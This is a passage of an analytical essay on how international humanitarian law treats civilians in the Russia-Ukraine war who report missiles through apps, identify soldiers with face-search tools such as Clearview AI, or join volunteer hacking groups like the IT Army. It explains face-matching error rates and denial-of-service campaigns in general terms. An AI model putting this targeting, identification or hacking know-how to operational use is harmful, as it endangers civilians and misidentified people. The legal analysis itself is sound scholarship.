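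The ePPO app's first reported success in combat came on 22 October 2022, when a Ukrainian crew shot down a Kalibr cruise missile after several people had reported it through the app. Hathaway and colleagues write that many more successes followed, but that Ukraine has released few details for security reasons, so nobody outside its armed forces can say how many missiles would have got through without the app. Ukrainians had downloaded ePPO more than 330,000 times by March 2023. It is separate from Diia, but Dan Maurer, a US Army lawyer, explains in the Lieber Institute's *A State’s Legal Duty to Warn its own Civilians* (2023) that users must first log in through a government app or portal that admits only adults.

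### When a report is part of the fighting

The legal argument depends on how soon, and for what, an army will use the information. In *Will the centre hold?*, Kubo Mačák (2023), an ICRC legal adviser writing in a personal capacity, quotes the rules on air warfare that a commission of jurists drafted in The Hague in 1923. The rules' definition of hostilities includes transmitting military information "for the immediate use of a belligerent". States never adopted the rules as a treaty, but the appeals judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal used this phrase in 2008 in *Strugar*, the case of a general convicted over the shelling of Dubrovnik. The International Criminal Court adopted the same interpretation in 2010.

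The judges distinguish direct from indirect participation in such cases largely by "immediate use". Yet their examples of direct participation include serving as a lookout or observer on behalf of military forces, with no condition about how soon the forces act. Someone who watches the sky at the army's invitation looks much like an observer. The judgment therefore partly supports both sides of the argument about phones.

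Mačák argues that reporting through an app amounts to direct participation only in exceptional cases. Most reports are too general or too minor to meet the threshold of harm. The experts whom the ICRC consulted agreed that a civilian who merely answers questions from passing soldiers is not participating directly, and Mačák sees no reason to treat a general question in an app differently. Direct causation is even harder to establish, because the harm depends on what the army does with the report. The report has to be an integral part of a specific operation, as when a civilian provides a particular target's exact coordinates for an attack. Belligerent nexus depends on the app and the message, since people may also report the enemy so that the authorities can warn or evacuate others.

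Mačák supports this reading by pointing out what would follow from a broader one. Displaced people who arrive at a camp often tell officials where they saw enemy troops, and a civilian air traffic controller may report approaching enemy aircraft as part of her job. If every such report counted as direct participation in hostilities, the enemy could lawfully kill all of these civilians.

Greipl and colleagues adopt Mačák's example of exact coordinates. They add that a report may also qualify if an attack is based primarily on it and the two are clearly linked in time. For this they cite Michael Schmitt and William Biggerstaff, two lawyers at American military colleges who take the broader view. Greipl and colleagues warn that even in such cases it will usually be difficult to find out whether anyone needed or used a particular report for targeting.

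In the Lieber Institute's *Are Civilians Reporting With Cell Phones Directly Participating in Hostilities?* (2022), Schmitt and Biggerstaff conclude that using ePPO meets all three parts of the test for direct participation. Harm only has to be likely, so a report counts even if radar has already found the missile or no battery can reach it. Causation is direct because a missile in flight leaves so little time between the report and the shot. They consider the nexus obvious because the developers designed the app to counter Russian air attacks. They also point out that an attacker does not have to count direct participants as civilian losses, so a Russian officer planning a strike on a barracks could ignore the death of someone living nearby who was using ePPO at the time.

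Maurer agrees with them and thinks that a report which only confirms what the radar shows is probably enough. He imagines a nurse who spots a drone from inside a hospital and reports it. Maurer thinks Russia could lawfully attack the nurse while he did so, but would first have to warn the hospital.

The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they mostly have different kinds of report in mind. Schmitt and Biggerstaff wrote about missiles and drones in flight, while Mačák wrote about apps in general, including those for reporting troops and vehicles on the ground. An ePPO report concerns one missile and goes to crews whose task is to shoot it down. Under Mačák's test, this looks like the exceptional case, even if it happens thousands of times. His air traffic controller is a poor counterexample because she reports aircraft to keep the airspace safe, whereas ePPO exists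 only to help air defence.

ePPO users may have a better argument in the ICRC's rule on defence against unlawful violence, which Schmitt and Biggerstaff do not discuss. If Russia fires a missile at a block of flats, it would be odd if it gained the right to kill a resident for helping to stop it. The resident seldom knows where a missile is heading, so the argument cannot cover every use of the app. But the side that fired the missile does know what it aimed at.

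The narrower reading is more convincing for e-Enemy. Hathaway and colleagues treat the two apps alike and conclude that anyone who uses either takes a direct part in hostilities under every main interpretation of the law. They rely on the ICRC's example of a civilian who transmits tactical targeting information for an attack. A report of a looted shop does not fit that example, nor does a photograph of a truck added to thousands of others on a map. A report of the trucks' position does fit if a battery is already firing at them.

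States have said little about reporting targets by phone, and their statements leave room for disagreement. Germany wrote in 2021 that transmitting tactical targeting information "for an attack" could amount to direct participation in hostilities. The US *Law of War Manual* covers information "of immediate use in combat operations" and mentions members of a ground observer corps, a description that fits ePPO users fairly well. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* goes further, treating the gathering of information on enemy operations by cyber means and passing it to one's own armed forces as an unambiguous case of direct participation. Mačák considers this too broad.

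Quinten DeGroote's *Learning Lessons From Ukraine*, published on the law blog *Opinio Juris* in June 2025, replies to Schmitt and Biggerstaff. It sides with the narrower view but adds little to the argument for it, and is mostly about what a state owes the civilians it recruits. DeGroote objects that Ukraine gave e-Enemy users no legal warning. Maurer made the same complaint about ePPO, and Greipl and colleagues would have such apps explain the risks during download, installation and use. DeGroote also argues that e-Enemy is itself a military objective, so Ukraine should have kept it separate from Diia, which people depend on for their passports and taxes. Diia's identity check was a good reason to use it, but ePPO uses a government login while remaining a separate program.

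### How long the loss of protection lasts

A report takes a few seconds to send, so a user who loses protection only while reporting runs little legal risk. Mačák holds that participation ends once the user has sent the information. The user's phone may still contain a photograph they sent, and the phone may be a military objective if the photograph is still useful, but carrying it is not participation. This matters because soldiers in Ukraine have killed people over what they found on the victims' phones.

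Schmitt and Biggerstaff think that under the ICRC's approach a user would lose protection while looking for something to report, but not just for having the app. They would also remove protection from someone who downloads it in order to set out on a spotting mission. They differ more from the ICRC on regular users, because they reject the "revolving door" and hold that a civilian who has established a pattern of reporting remains a lawful target between reports until she definitively stops. If she stops but leaves the app on her phone, they think she should bear the risk that the enemy believes she is still reporting.

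Hathaway and colleagues fear that a broad approach could expose much of Ukraine's population to attack, since Diia was on about 19 million phones in 2023. Schmitt and Biggerstaff's version avoids this by requiring more than having the app. But Hathaway and colleagues ask questions about patterns that are hard to answer, including whether two reports a year apart make a pattern and whether a user who wants her protection back must delete the app. They also point out that how often a willing user reports depends mainly on how often the enemy comes near. Under Schmitt and Biggerstaff's version, a woman who lives under the flight path of Russian drones could become a permanent target, while an equally willing user in a quieter town would not.

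### What AI changes

An army that receives a raw photograph has to work out what it shows and where it was taken. Volunteers have long been able to do this themselves. According to SWCS, the US Army's special warfare school, two Twitter users identified more than 400 vehicles in the first ten days of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. That took skill and patience, and a commercial AI model can partly replace both. A volunteer who uses a model to identify the vehicle and the street sends the army something much closer to a finished target.

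There is a good argument that this brings her closer to the harm. A gunner could act on her message without waiting for an analyst, so less time and fewer decisions separate it from the explosion. An attack can also rest mainly on a complete report, and Greipl and colleagues think reporting may qualify in that case, among others. Her work also resembles that of people who collect data for a drone strike.

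Under the ICRC's test, a civilian who reports a target is directly participating in hostilities only if her report is an integral part of a specific operation, because someone else has to fire. The quality of the report does not settle the question. If she uses a model to label every military vehicle in a set of old photographs and posts the results online, her work is not part of any operation, however good it is. She does take part in an attack if an artillery battery asks her whether the trucks are still in the square and she sends a photograph of them, even if the photograph is blurred and she used no AI.

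AI makes direct participation more likely without changing what counts as direct participation. Armies are more likely to use a target that needs no further analysis, because they can use it at once. The American approach may give the analysis itself more weight, since picking out targets matters to combat operations and is traditionally soldiers' work. An American officer might therefore regard a volunteer who picks out targets with a chatbot as a direct participant when the ICRC would not.

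The model may also be wrong. IHL requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, so a commander should not fire based only on a chatbot's answer forwarded by a stranger. Checking the answer puts an analyst back between the volunteer and the attack, but that does not necessarily put her outside the operation, because the integral-part rule allows for several people between an act and the harm. A volunteer who sends an artillery battery the wrong street in good faith has probably still taken a direct part in hostilities, just as a civilian who shoots at a soldier and misses has.

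AI on the army's side may affect a volunteer's legal status more than the model on her phone. Peperkamp writes that Ukraine uses AI to combine ePPO reports with radar and other data and estimate where a missile is going. If software did the same for ground targets and sent a matching report straight to the nearest battery, a volunteer who thought she was contributing general intelligence would be supplying information for a particular strike, with no way of knowing it. The ICRC's exception for people who are completely unaware of their role would probably not help her, because she knows that her report goes to the army. Her best protection would be that the enemy could not see how the software used her report either, and would have to give her the benefit of the doubt.

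### One photograph, three recipients

A woman might photograph a row of enemy trucks in her town and use a commercial AI model to identify what kind they are and which street they are on.

She may send the photograph and the answer to her family so that they stay away. Greipl and colleagues find neither harm nor belligerent nexus in such a warning. Schmitt reaches the same result for a different reason in the Lieber Institute's *Using Cellphones to Gather and Transmit Military Information, A Postscript* (2022), which discusses Sentry, an app that warned Syrians of air raids. He accepts that a report could directly harm the attacker's operations, because fighters could also read the warnings and take cover. But he finds no belligerent nexus, because Sentry's purpose was to protect civilians. The result depends on how a person uses the tool. If the woman's brother commands a mortar team and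 she writes to him so that he can shell the trucks, her message is no longer a family warning.

She may instead send the photograph to an app that merges thousands of reports. She now means to help one side against the other, so the belligerent nexus is probably present. Under the narrower reading she would normally keep her protection, because her report adds to a general picture and belongs to no specific operation, and she sends it without any particular attack in view. Even if an attack follows, she would lose protection only if her report could be connected with it. The presence of many other people sending reports does not protect her in itself, just as it does not protect lookouts at an ambush. Her protection becomes much weaker if the army treats the app as a fire-control system and acts on each report within minutes. On the American approach she may already be a participant if the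 information is of immediate use in combat, and regular reporting could also make her a target between reports.

Finally, she may send the model's coordinates to a battery that is waiting for them. The shells are likely to destroy the trucks, her message is an integral part of the attack, and she sends it to help one side against the other. Mačák, Greipl and colleagues, and Schmitt and Biggerstaff would all regard her as a direct participant. Her use of the model to prepare the coordinates for this attack would also count as direct participation. In Mačák's view, she regains her protection once she has sent the coordinates and has no further role, but not if she stays to tell the gunners where the shells are landing.

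An enemy soldier across the street would see the same thing in all three cases, so unless he knows more, he must presume that she is protected.

### The moral argument

IHL gives a Ukrainian who reports a Russian missile the same status as a Russian who reports a Ukrainian one. Russia's own reporting app, Radar, works in almost the same way as ePPO. Many people feel that the two users differ morally, because one is defending a country against invasion and the other is helping the invader. Peperkamp, of the Netherlands Defence Academy, examines that intuition using two schools of just war theory.

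The American philosopher Michael Walzer defends something close to the legal position. In Walzer's view, soldiers are instruments of their states and are not responsible for whether the war is just, so soldiers on both sides are moral equals. They may attack each other because each side threatens the other. Civilians are immune because they pose no threat. Those who supply what soldiers need to fight lose that immunity while they do so, but those who supply what soldiers need to live, such as food, keep it. Peperkamp places ePPO users with the people who make weapons. Walzer's standard for losing immunity is looser than the law's, since IHL does not treat munitions workers as direct participants.

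Revisionists such as Jeff McMahan reject the moral equality of soldiers and apply the ordinary morality of self-defence to war. Under that morality, a person who wrongly attacks someone may not kill the victim for fighting back. On this view Russian soldiers in Ukraine pose an unjust threat, so a Ukrainian who reports them does not forfeit her right to life, however directly she contributes to an attack. By the same reasoning, a Russian who uses Radar to protect an airbase from which bombers attack Ukrainian cities has a much weaker claim to that right, but one who reports a drone heading for a block of flats is defending people who have a right not to be killed.

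Peperkamp finds the revisionist conclusion understandable but doubts that it could work as a rule for armies. Each side usually believes that its own cause is just. If the law gave fewer rights to soldiers fighting for an unjust cause, they would have less reason to limit the damage they do, since they would already count as wrongdoers, and their opponents might feel free to ignore the rules in a fight against evil. Many Russian soldiers have also been misled or coerced. These are strong reasons to keep the law equal for both sides, since a law that treated a Ukrainian spotter differently from a Russian one would probably protect fewer people, but they do not show that shooting the Ukrainian spotter is morally right.

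Cécile Fabre, another revisionist, objects to Walzer on different grounds. Fabre argues that most civilians who contribute to a war, whether they supply weapons or food, do too little to become liable to attack. Peperkamp develops this into a sliding scale. A soldier might be justified in confiscating the phone of someone who made a small contribution, but killing her would be justified only if her contribution were direct and significant. But hardly anyone can measure how much a single report contributes, least of all a soldier in the field. Peperkamp concludes that states should in principle keep civilians out of such work, and should at least tell them what they risk. ePPO is the hardest case for that conclusion, because the missiles it helps to stop may be heading for civilians. Peperkamp concedes that the essay cannot determine how those benefits compare with the risks.

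On Fabre's view, using a commercial AI model could weaken a spotter's moral claim to protection. One photograph among thousands rarely decides anything, so the person who sent it arguably does not deserve to die for it. If a model enables her to send a complete target that the army would otherwise have missed, she contributes far more to the attack. The ICRC's legal test does not weigh contributions in this way, so two people who send reports for a specific attack can both lose legal protection, even if one report was decisive and the other superfluous.

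## Identifying people

A photograph of an enemy truck may also show its driver. With a face-search tool, a volunteer can sometimes find the driver's name, home town and mother's social media profile within minutes. Ukrainian officials and outside researchers have used such tools on soldiers, prisoners, corpses and people suspected of working for the occupiers. Identifying someone this way seldom amounts to direct participation in hostilities. It can still do serious harm, especially if the identification is wrong, and other rules limit what anyone may do with a correct one.

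### How a face search works

The software uses a neural network to turn a face into a list of numbers called an embedding, which usually has several hundred entries. Developers train the network to produce similar embeddings for pictures of the same person and dissimilar ones for pictures of different people. The collection of stored faces is called the gallery.

A common measure is cosine similarity, which for two lists a and b equals (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖). It is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The operator can ask for a fixed number of the best candidates or for everyone above a threshold. Raising the threshold returns fewer wrong people but misses more people who are in the gallery. A ranking without a threshold always returns a top candidate, even if the soldier in the picture has never posted a photograph.

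A facial recognition search returns more false matches as the number of faces it searches grows. Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, cite a false match rate of one in a million for good photographs. At that rate, a search through 100 million people would wrongly match about 100 of them. The operator can avoid this by setting a much stricter match threshold, but the search will then miss more of the right people.

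### Poor pictures and dead faces

Cuellar and colleagues tested how poor picture quality affects facial recognition. They generated artificial faces, degraded them step by step and searched for each one in a gallery of 167. The software missed more people as quality fell, especially with blur and low resolution. False matches were rarer than misses, but they peaked when the pictures were close to their original quality, when an investigator is least likely to doubt the result. Error rates were higher for women and for Black people. The test used one open-source system and a small gallery, so it gives little idea of how many false matches a search of the whole web would return.

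Dead faces are harder still to identify. *Facial recognition for disaster victim identification* (Michalski, Malec and colleagues, 2024) tested a commercial program on photographs from an Australian forensic institute, searching a database of more than 3.3 million people. The program could not extract a usable embedding, the numerical representation it uses to compare faces, from 76 per cent of the photographs. The failure rate was 11 per cent for frontal portraits, but 39 per cent for portraits of burned faces. Among the usable portraits, the program ranked the right person first 46 per cent of the time and placed them in the top 100 candidates only 53 per cent of the time. At the setting that produced the 46 per cent result, it also returned at least one false candidate in 40 per cent of searches for people who were not in the database.

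Battlefield photographs are probably worse than these. But soldiers may have posted dozens of recent pictures of themselves, while the Australian database held only a few official portraits of each person.

Match thresholds set using living faces may also be unreliable for dead ones. Cornett, Bolme and colleagues, in *Effects of Postmortem Decomposition on Face Recognition*, photographed 42 donated bodies as they decomposed. Several programs still recognised moderately decomposed faces, but all of them failed on badly deformed ones. One program produced far more false matches than its developers' calibration on living faces predicted, and the wrongly matched pairs tended to share discolouration and expression. The images being searched were also of dead faces, so a search of social media might not produce this error.

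People who check a face match can also make mistakes. In *The Reliability of Facial Recognition of Deceased Persons on Photographs*, Caplova asked people to match a dead face to one of five photographs. The median score was 78.1 per cent for professionals and 80.0 per cent for students. A correction to *Post-mortem to ante-mortem facial image comparison for deceased migrant identification* (Wilkinson, Pizzolato and colleagues, 2024) gives error rates for a more formal method of human comparison of 6.9 per cent for false matches and 10.3 per cent for missed ones. A volunteer checking the results of a face search has a harder task than the people in these studies, because the software has already selected the strangers who look most like the dead person.

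Volunteers may want to repair a damaged face with an AI image generator before running a face search, but they would then be searching partly for features that the generator made up. *FlowID* (Ripoll, Bertoin and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that removes injuries from photographs of the dead while trying to preserve their identity. It is meant for relatives, who can look at a less distressing picture and say whether they know the person, rather than for face searches. One of its developers works for the ICRC, and forensic teams in South America have begun to use it.

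### Clearview AI in Ukraine

The American company Clearview AI sells police forces and other public bodies a tool that searches for faces in photographs it has copied from the web without asking the people in them. Days after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, wrote to Ukrainian officials offering free access and training. The company's gallery already held about two billion pictures from VKontakte, a Russian social network. According to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine employs Clearview AI facial recognition*, Clearview did not offer the tool to Russia.

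The most recent detailed figures come from Bergengruen's *Ukraine's 'Secret Weapon' Against Russia Is a Controversial U.S. Tech Company*, published in November 2023. By then, more than 1,500 officials in 18 Ukrainian agencies were using Clearview AI, still free of charge. They had run at least 350,000 searches and identified more than 230,000 Russian soldiers and officials. Clearview's gallery had grown to 40 billion images. The company advertises 99.85 per cent accuracy, and Leonid Tymchenko, Ukraine's deputy interior minister, said that the tool often recognised dead soldiers even when photographs were grainy or faces were partly burned. Neither statement shows how many of the 230,000 identifications were wrong.

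Officials used the tool for much more than naming enemy soldiers:

- Guards looked for infiltrators at checkpoints and identified people who had lost their papers.
- Prosecutors for Crimea identified more than 70 members of a militia that had helped Russia occupy the peninsula, and the authorities arrested them when they entered Ukrainian-held territory.
- The same office found 198 children whom Russia had taken, partly by searching Russian families' photographs.
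- Investigators identified Ukrainian business owners who had gone on working with Russian companies.
- The interior ministry published a searchable list of dead Russian soldiers, with more than 71,000 names by mid-November 2023.

Some of these uses are ordinary police work, and Ukrainian officials want to keep the tool after the war. Tetiana Avdieieva, a Ukrainian human rights lawyer, told Bergengruen that the authorities could later turn it against activists. Several European regulators have found Clearview's collection of photographs unlawful. The company is still contesting its British fine and argues that an order to delete data could put it out of business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

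Volunteers were not supposed to have access. Ton-That told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that Clearview had not directly signed up anyone from the IT Army, the volunteer hacking force that Ukraine's government had called together. He said somebody might have shared a screenshot. Clearview could train its official users and close their accounts, and Ukraine is responsible for what its officials do with the results.

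Public face-search sites have no such barrier. *Seeing Through the Fog of War*, a summary of reporting by the *New York Times*, describes how a researcher at Bellingcat, a group that investigates using publicly available material, used a Russian app to identify soldiers. Videos showed the men mailing home what they had looted from Ukrainian houses. Like Clearview, the app drew on VKontakte photographs, but any customer could use it.

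### What the volunteer does with the name

Suppose a volunteer finds a video of an enemy soldier loading a stolen washing machine onto a truck. She gets a possible name from a face search and confirms it from his tattoo and his friends' photographs. Whether she takes a direct part in hostilities depends on what she does with the identification.

If she sends the video and the name to a prosecutor, she keeps her protection. A trial might remove the soldier from the army, but only after an investigation, an arrest and a court's decision. The harm to the army is too remote to be direct, even if the prosecutor works for the government he is fighting.

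The volunteer also keeps her protection from attack if she writes to the soldier's mother to say that he is a looter or has been killed. The message may be cruel, but grief does not count as death, injury or destruction under the test. The message might turn the mother against the war and weaken the army in the long run, but propaganda works the same way, and the ICRC treats it as indirect participation. The answer could change if the volunteer posed as one of the soldier's comrades, coaxed the mother into revealing where his unit slept and passed the address to a waiting artillery battery, because she would then be collecting information for an attack.

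A civilian who passes on an enemy soldier's name and location for a planned strike is participating directly in hostilities, because her information is an integral part of the attack. The location matters more than the name. In a war between states, soldiers may attack an enemy soldier because he belongs to the armed forces, so they rarely need his name unless they are hunting a particular officer.

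Identifying individuals matters more in wars with armed groups, whose fighters often wear ordinary clothes. An army's only reason to think a man on a motorcycle is a fighter may be that his face matched a picture of one. If the match is wrong, a strike may kill a civilian. A high similarity score from a volunteer does not by itself satisfy the attacker's duty to verify the target.

A correctly matched person is not necessarily a lawful target. Medics are protected, as are soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Suspected collaborators are usually civilians, and running a town hall for an occupier or selling it fuel is not direct participation in hostilities. If a volunteer knowingly gave such a person's address to people who meant to kill him, she could share responsibility for a war crime.

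Newer tools may make it quicker to locate a person from an image of their face. *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) describes a prototype that could follow a match with automated research into a person's online identity, background and associates. A volunteer with a similar tool could produce a list of places where a soldier is likely to be. Making the list would not by itself make her a direct participant, but sending it to people planning to attack him could.

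### Prisoners

Volunteers who keep their protection from attack can still break other rules. Article 13 of the Third Geneva Convention requires states to protect prisoners of war from violence, intimidation, insults and "public curiosity". In *Shielding prisoners of war from public curiosity*, ICRC legal adviser Mahnad (2022) interprets the last phrase to cover pictures, recordings of interrogations, private letters and other personal data, even when the publisher means no harm and the prisoner appears willing. Prisoners depend entirely on their captors, so their consent counts for little. Publicity can also endanger them after their release, since some people at home may treat surrender as treason.

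The duty rests mainly on states, but a volunteer who publishes prisoners' faces in connection with the war may also be bound by it. A government that holds prisoners must protect them from its own supporters. Mahnad also asks news organisations and social media companies to keep such pictures out of circulation.

As an exception, a publisher may identify a prisoner if there is a public interest in doing so, for instance because he is a senior officer or prosecutors want him, or if it is in the prisoner's own vital interest, as when he has gone missing. The publication must still respect his dignity. A publisher may show prisoners in humiliating situations only if there is a compelling public interest, such as exposing serious violations, and the pictures must not reveal who they are. Face search makes this last condition harder to meet in practice, because anyone can now try to identify an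 unblurred face they don't recognize.

The UK government's *Public curiosity in the 1949 Geneva Conventions* notes that Article 27 of the Fourth Convention also protects civilians in enemy hands from public curiosity. The article usually doesn't cover suspected collaborators arrested by their own government, because it mainly protects people against a state of which they are not nationals. These detainees must rely on human rights law and national law, including the presumption of innocence. A volunteer who posts a neighbour's face labelled "traitor" may therefore expose him to a mob without breaking any rule on public curiosity.

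### The dead and their families

Ukraine's messages to Russian families show how difficult the rules on the dead can be to apply. According to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI facial recognition being used to deliver news*, Tymchenko's ministry wanted to counter Russian denials of heavy losses, and Ukraine's digital minister said officials wrote to relatives so that they could collect the bodies. IAPP's *Ukraine's use of facial recognition to identify dead Russian soldiers could backfire* (2022) reported that by April 2022 Ukraine had scanned more than 8,600 dead soldiers and contacted 582 families, some of whom received a picture of the body. Analysts feared that this would harden Russian support for the war.

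Mahnad extends the protection from public curiosity to dead combatants in enemy hands and warns that publishing their names can violate it. The Convention instead provides for each side to send the information to the ICRC's Central Tracing Agency, which forwards it to the other state and to the families. The public list of dead Russians is hard to reconcile with Mahnad's reading. The best argument for the list is that Russia's denials could leave families with no other way to learn the truth, but that supports a private message to a wife or mother much better than a picture of the corpse or a page that strangers can search.

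Publishing a picture of a dead soldier is rarely an international crime in itself. *Visual representation of armed conflict-related deaths* (Santini, 2025) reviews cases in which courts in Germany, Sweden, Finland and the Netherlands convicted people of war crimes for taking or sharing pictures of the dead, even without proof that they had mutilated the bodies. Most had posed with a corpse or mocked it, for example by smiling and making a victory sign. A volunteer who adds a jeering caption to a dead man's name and face is closer to those cases than one who sends the same picture to a forensic service.

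### What investigators hold back

People who document war crimes need to keep evidence that they should not always publish. The Berkeley Protocol, a set of international guidelines for investigations based on openly available material, suggests that investigators limit what they show out of respect for dignity, for example by "not showing the full extent of suffering or violence" when this is unnecessary (quoted in Santini). Mahnad recommends blurring faces and altering voices. Investigators can do this in the published version and keep the original for a court, which will need to see the face.

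Santini points out that blurring a picture does not settle where it appears, how a caption frames it or how it affects the people who see it. The European Court of Human Rights considered such questions after a mass-circulation magazine printed a photograph of a murdered French prefect, and found that the wide distribution had deepened the family's trauma.

The strongest reason for restraint is that the name may be wrong. American police have arrested innocent people after face searches, and Cuellar and colleagues cite seven confirmed misidentifications, six of them of Black people. Some officers had described an unverified result as a "100% match". Police have to bring a suspect before a judge, who can release him, but when a volunteer posts the wrong name, no court oversees what happens next. The innocent man's family may receive threats, or a message saying that he is dead. The volunteer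 can reduce this risk by treating the match as a lead, looking for evidence other than the face, such as a unit badge or a dated post from the same place, and sending the result to a prosecutor instead of publishing it.

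## Hacking with AI assistants and agents

A hacker can damage an army's computers on her own from any country with an internet connection, whereas naming an enemy soldier does harm only if somebody acts on the name. AI systems can now do much of the hacker's work. Most volunteer hacking in the war between Russia and Ukraine has been much cruder, however, and most of it has hit civilian targets.

### The IT Army and its rivals

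On 26 February 2022, two days after Russia's full-scale invasion began, Mykhailo Fedorov called for volunteers to join what became the IT Army of Ukraine. Its Telegram channel reached about 300,000 subscribers within weeks, though nobody knows how many of them ever took part in an attack. Administrators posted targets two or three times a week and pointed volunteers to ready-made tools. The usual method was a denial-of-service attack, which floods a website or server with requests until it stops responding. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) also describes a less public in-house team that probably has links to Ukraine's defence and intelligence services.

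In March 2022 Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, insisted that the country's volunteers attacked only what they considered military targets, according to Fortune's *Ukraine digital army brews cyberattacks, intel and infowar* (2022). But the IT Army's targets included banks, online pharmacies and food delivery services. The damage was usually temporary because the owners restored their servers and improved their defences, according to CEPA's *Ukraine volunteer IT army confronts tech legal challenges*.

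The IT Army's attacks continued after its Telegram channel shrank and news coverage faded. By 2025 it claimed to draw on 70,000 servers in 171 countries. It ran a leaderboard of the most active volunteers, and its software let them schedule their participation in advance, according to the Kyiv Post. One technology expert told the newspaper that his children, aged 13 and 11, regularly joined in. The Russian security firm F6 ranked the group as the most active attacking Russia. The Record's *Ukraine's IT Army keeps up attacks on Russia despite waning media hype* reports that F6 also saw it turning to regional telecom operators, especially near the border.

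The group's relationship with the state is still unclear. Its spokesperson, known as Ted, calls it "unofficial", according to The Star's *Ukraine ‘hacktivists’ fighting Russia on digital front* (2024), and Fedorov's ministry describes the IT Army as a separate volunteer community. Russia's foreign ministry claims that Ukraine's defence ministry runs it. *Ukraine’s Cyber Defence Evolution* (March 2026), from NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn (CCDCOE), still describes the group's legal status as ambiguous. Some volunteers have appeared much closer to the military. *The Cyber Corps* (Soesanto, 2026) discusses a split inside the IT Army and a smaller group, the Cyber Corps, which appeared on Telegram in July 2024 and claimed that military intelligence officers had created it. Members of the IT Army's public side are almost certainly civilians, because it is too loosely organised for them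 to be combatants.

On the Russian side, KillNet and NoName057(16) have run long denial-of-service campaigns against Ukraine and the countries that support it. KillNet reportedly called for attacks on hospital websites. *Russian hackers attack Europe for the Motherland* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that NoName057(16) launched the "Patriotic Online Games" in June 2026, offering Russians cryptocurrency for attacks on European targets. Two newer groups, TwoNet and the IT Army of Russia, emerged in early 2025 and also try to recruit employees of Ukrainian organisations, according to Odessa Journal's *New Russian hacker groups target Ukraine and its allies*.

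*Cyber Threat Landscape of the Russia Ukraine War* (Beyeler and Chaugny, 2026), from the security company CybelAngel, counts the attacks that hackers on both sides claimed between January 2025 and January 2026. About 1,650 were against Ukrainian organisations and fewer than 600 against Russian ones. Hackers tend to exaggerate, so the figures are better evidence of how much each side advertises than of how much damage it does.

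### The ICRC's eight rules

In October 2023 the ICRC published rules for civilians who hack in connection with an armed conflict. In substance, ICRC's *Eight rules for “civilian hackers” during war* tells them to:

1. attack no civilian objects, which include companies, public services and private property;
2. use no malware or other tool that spreads by itself and damages military and civilian systems alike;
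3. do everything feasible to spare civilians when attacking a military target, and stop if the harm to them could become excessive;
4. leave medical and humanitarian facilities alone entirely;
5. attack nothing that the population needs to survive, such as drinking water, and nothing that could release dangerous forces, such as a dam;
6. make no threats of violence to spread terror among civilians;
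7. encourage or help nobody to violate IHL;
8. follow the rules even if the enemy does not.

The ICRC wrote these rules in plain language for hackers, but each restates existing law. ICRC legal adviser Tilman Rodenhäuser explains the legal basis of each rule in *Civilian hackers in war* (Rodenhäuser, 2026) and notes that breaking most of them can be a war crime.

The first rule depends on what counts as an "attack". Some states think a cyber operation is an attack only if it causes physical damage or something comparable. On that view, a hacker who blocks a bank's website has not attacked it. The ICRC and several states also count operations that disable a system without physically damaging it, and Costa Rica has said that encrypting civilian data for ransom is an attack even though the effect is reversible. Rodenhäuser argues that even on the narrower view, hackers may not target civilians.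 Additional Protocol I requires the parties to a conflict to direct their military operations only against military objectives, even when those operations are not attacks, and to take constant care to spare civilians. Merely collecting information is different, because IHL does not prohibit espionage.

The ICRC sent the rules to hacker groups, some of which told the BBC that they would ignore them (Tidy, 2023, *Rules of engagement issued to hacktivists after chaos*). Within days, KillNet and the IT Army said that they would comply. There is little sign that the rules had much effect. In the Kyiv Post's 2025 article, Ted spoke proudly of hitting 34 financial organisations, and the IT Army claimed to have disrupted the internet connections of 200,000 residents and businesses in Moscow and St Petersburg. Unless the Russian military was using these services, they were civilian objects.

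### Which hackers lose their protection

A hacker can violate IHL without losing her protection from attack, and vice versa. Greipl and colleagues conclude that a civilian who hacks to disrupt a party's military operations is likely taking a direct part in hostilities, but only while the hacking operation lasts. Disrupting deployments, logistics or communications can be enough harm, even without physical damage.

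Some volunteers have clearly gone that far. According to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine’s Cyber Volunteers Watched Russian Drones Fly Into NATO Airspace*, hackers from a Ukrainian group called Fenix read the messages of Russian drone operators for six months in 2025 and passed them live to Ukrainian forces, who used them to strike command posts and launch sites. The hackers were spying, which IHL permits, but they were also supplying tactical intelligence for strikes, which exposes them to attack. The IT Army says it has disabled surveillance cameras to help Ukrainian drones get through. If so, the volunteers who did it were probably an integral part of the drone strikes.

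A civilian who blocks a civilian website usually does not take a direct part in hostilities. An act that harms only civilians counts as direct participation only if it is likely to cause death, injury or destruction, and a website outage of a few hours seldom does. On 2 December 2026 the pro-Russian group Matryoshka 424 replaced the homepage of Kyiv's electricity distributor with a propaganda image, while residents were relying on the site to cope with power cuts caused by Russian strikes. *Russian hackers target Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports no physical damage to the grid from the hack, so the hackers probably did not take a direct part in hostilities. Greipl and colleagues would still regard such an operation against a civilian service as unlawful, and they say that states must suppress it or prosecute those responsible.

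So an enemy may shoot a hacker for jamming an army's radio network but not for blocking a city's power company. Rodenhäuser explains that the test identifies participation of a military kind, which justifies military force. Ukraine could prosecute the Matryoshka hackers if it caught them. Even when a hacker takes part, the ICRC urges armies to consider whether they need a bomb, since a cyber operation against her computer may stop her without killing her neighbours.

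Group attacks raise a further problem because each volunteer contributes very little. Rodenhäuser applies the integral-part rule narrowly to these attacks. Installing an app for them is not direct participation by itself, and neither is lending a device to a network of computers for unspecified future operations, but adding the device's computing power to a specific operation against a military target could be. A volunteer who schedules her laptop to join whatever attack the IT Army's administrators choose next week therefore probably keeps her protection, even if the target turns out to be a military server. Her claim to protection is weaker if she knows the target when she sets the schedule.

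The same reasoning applies to writing software. Someone who develops software for an army's general use resembles a worker in an arms factory, while someone who writes malware to exploit a particular weakness in an enemy system may be taking a direct part in hostilities. Whether they used an AI model to write the code does not affect this analysis.

### Three volunteers with AI systems

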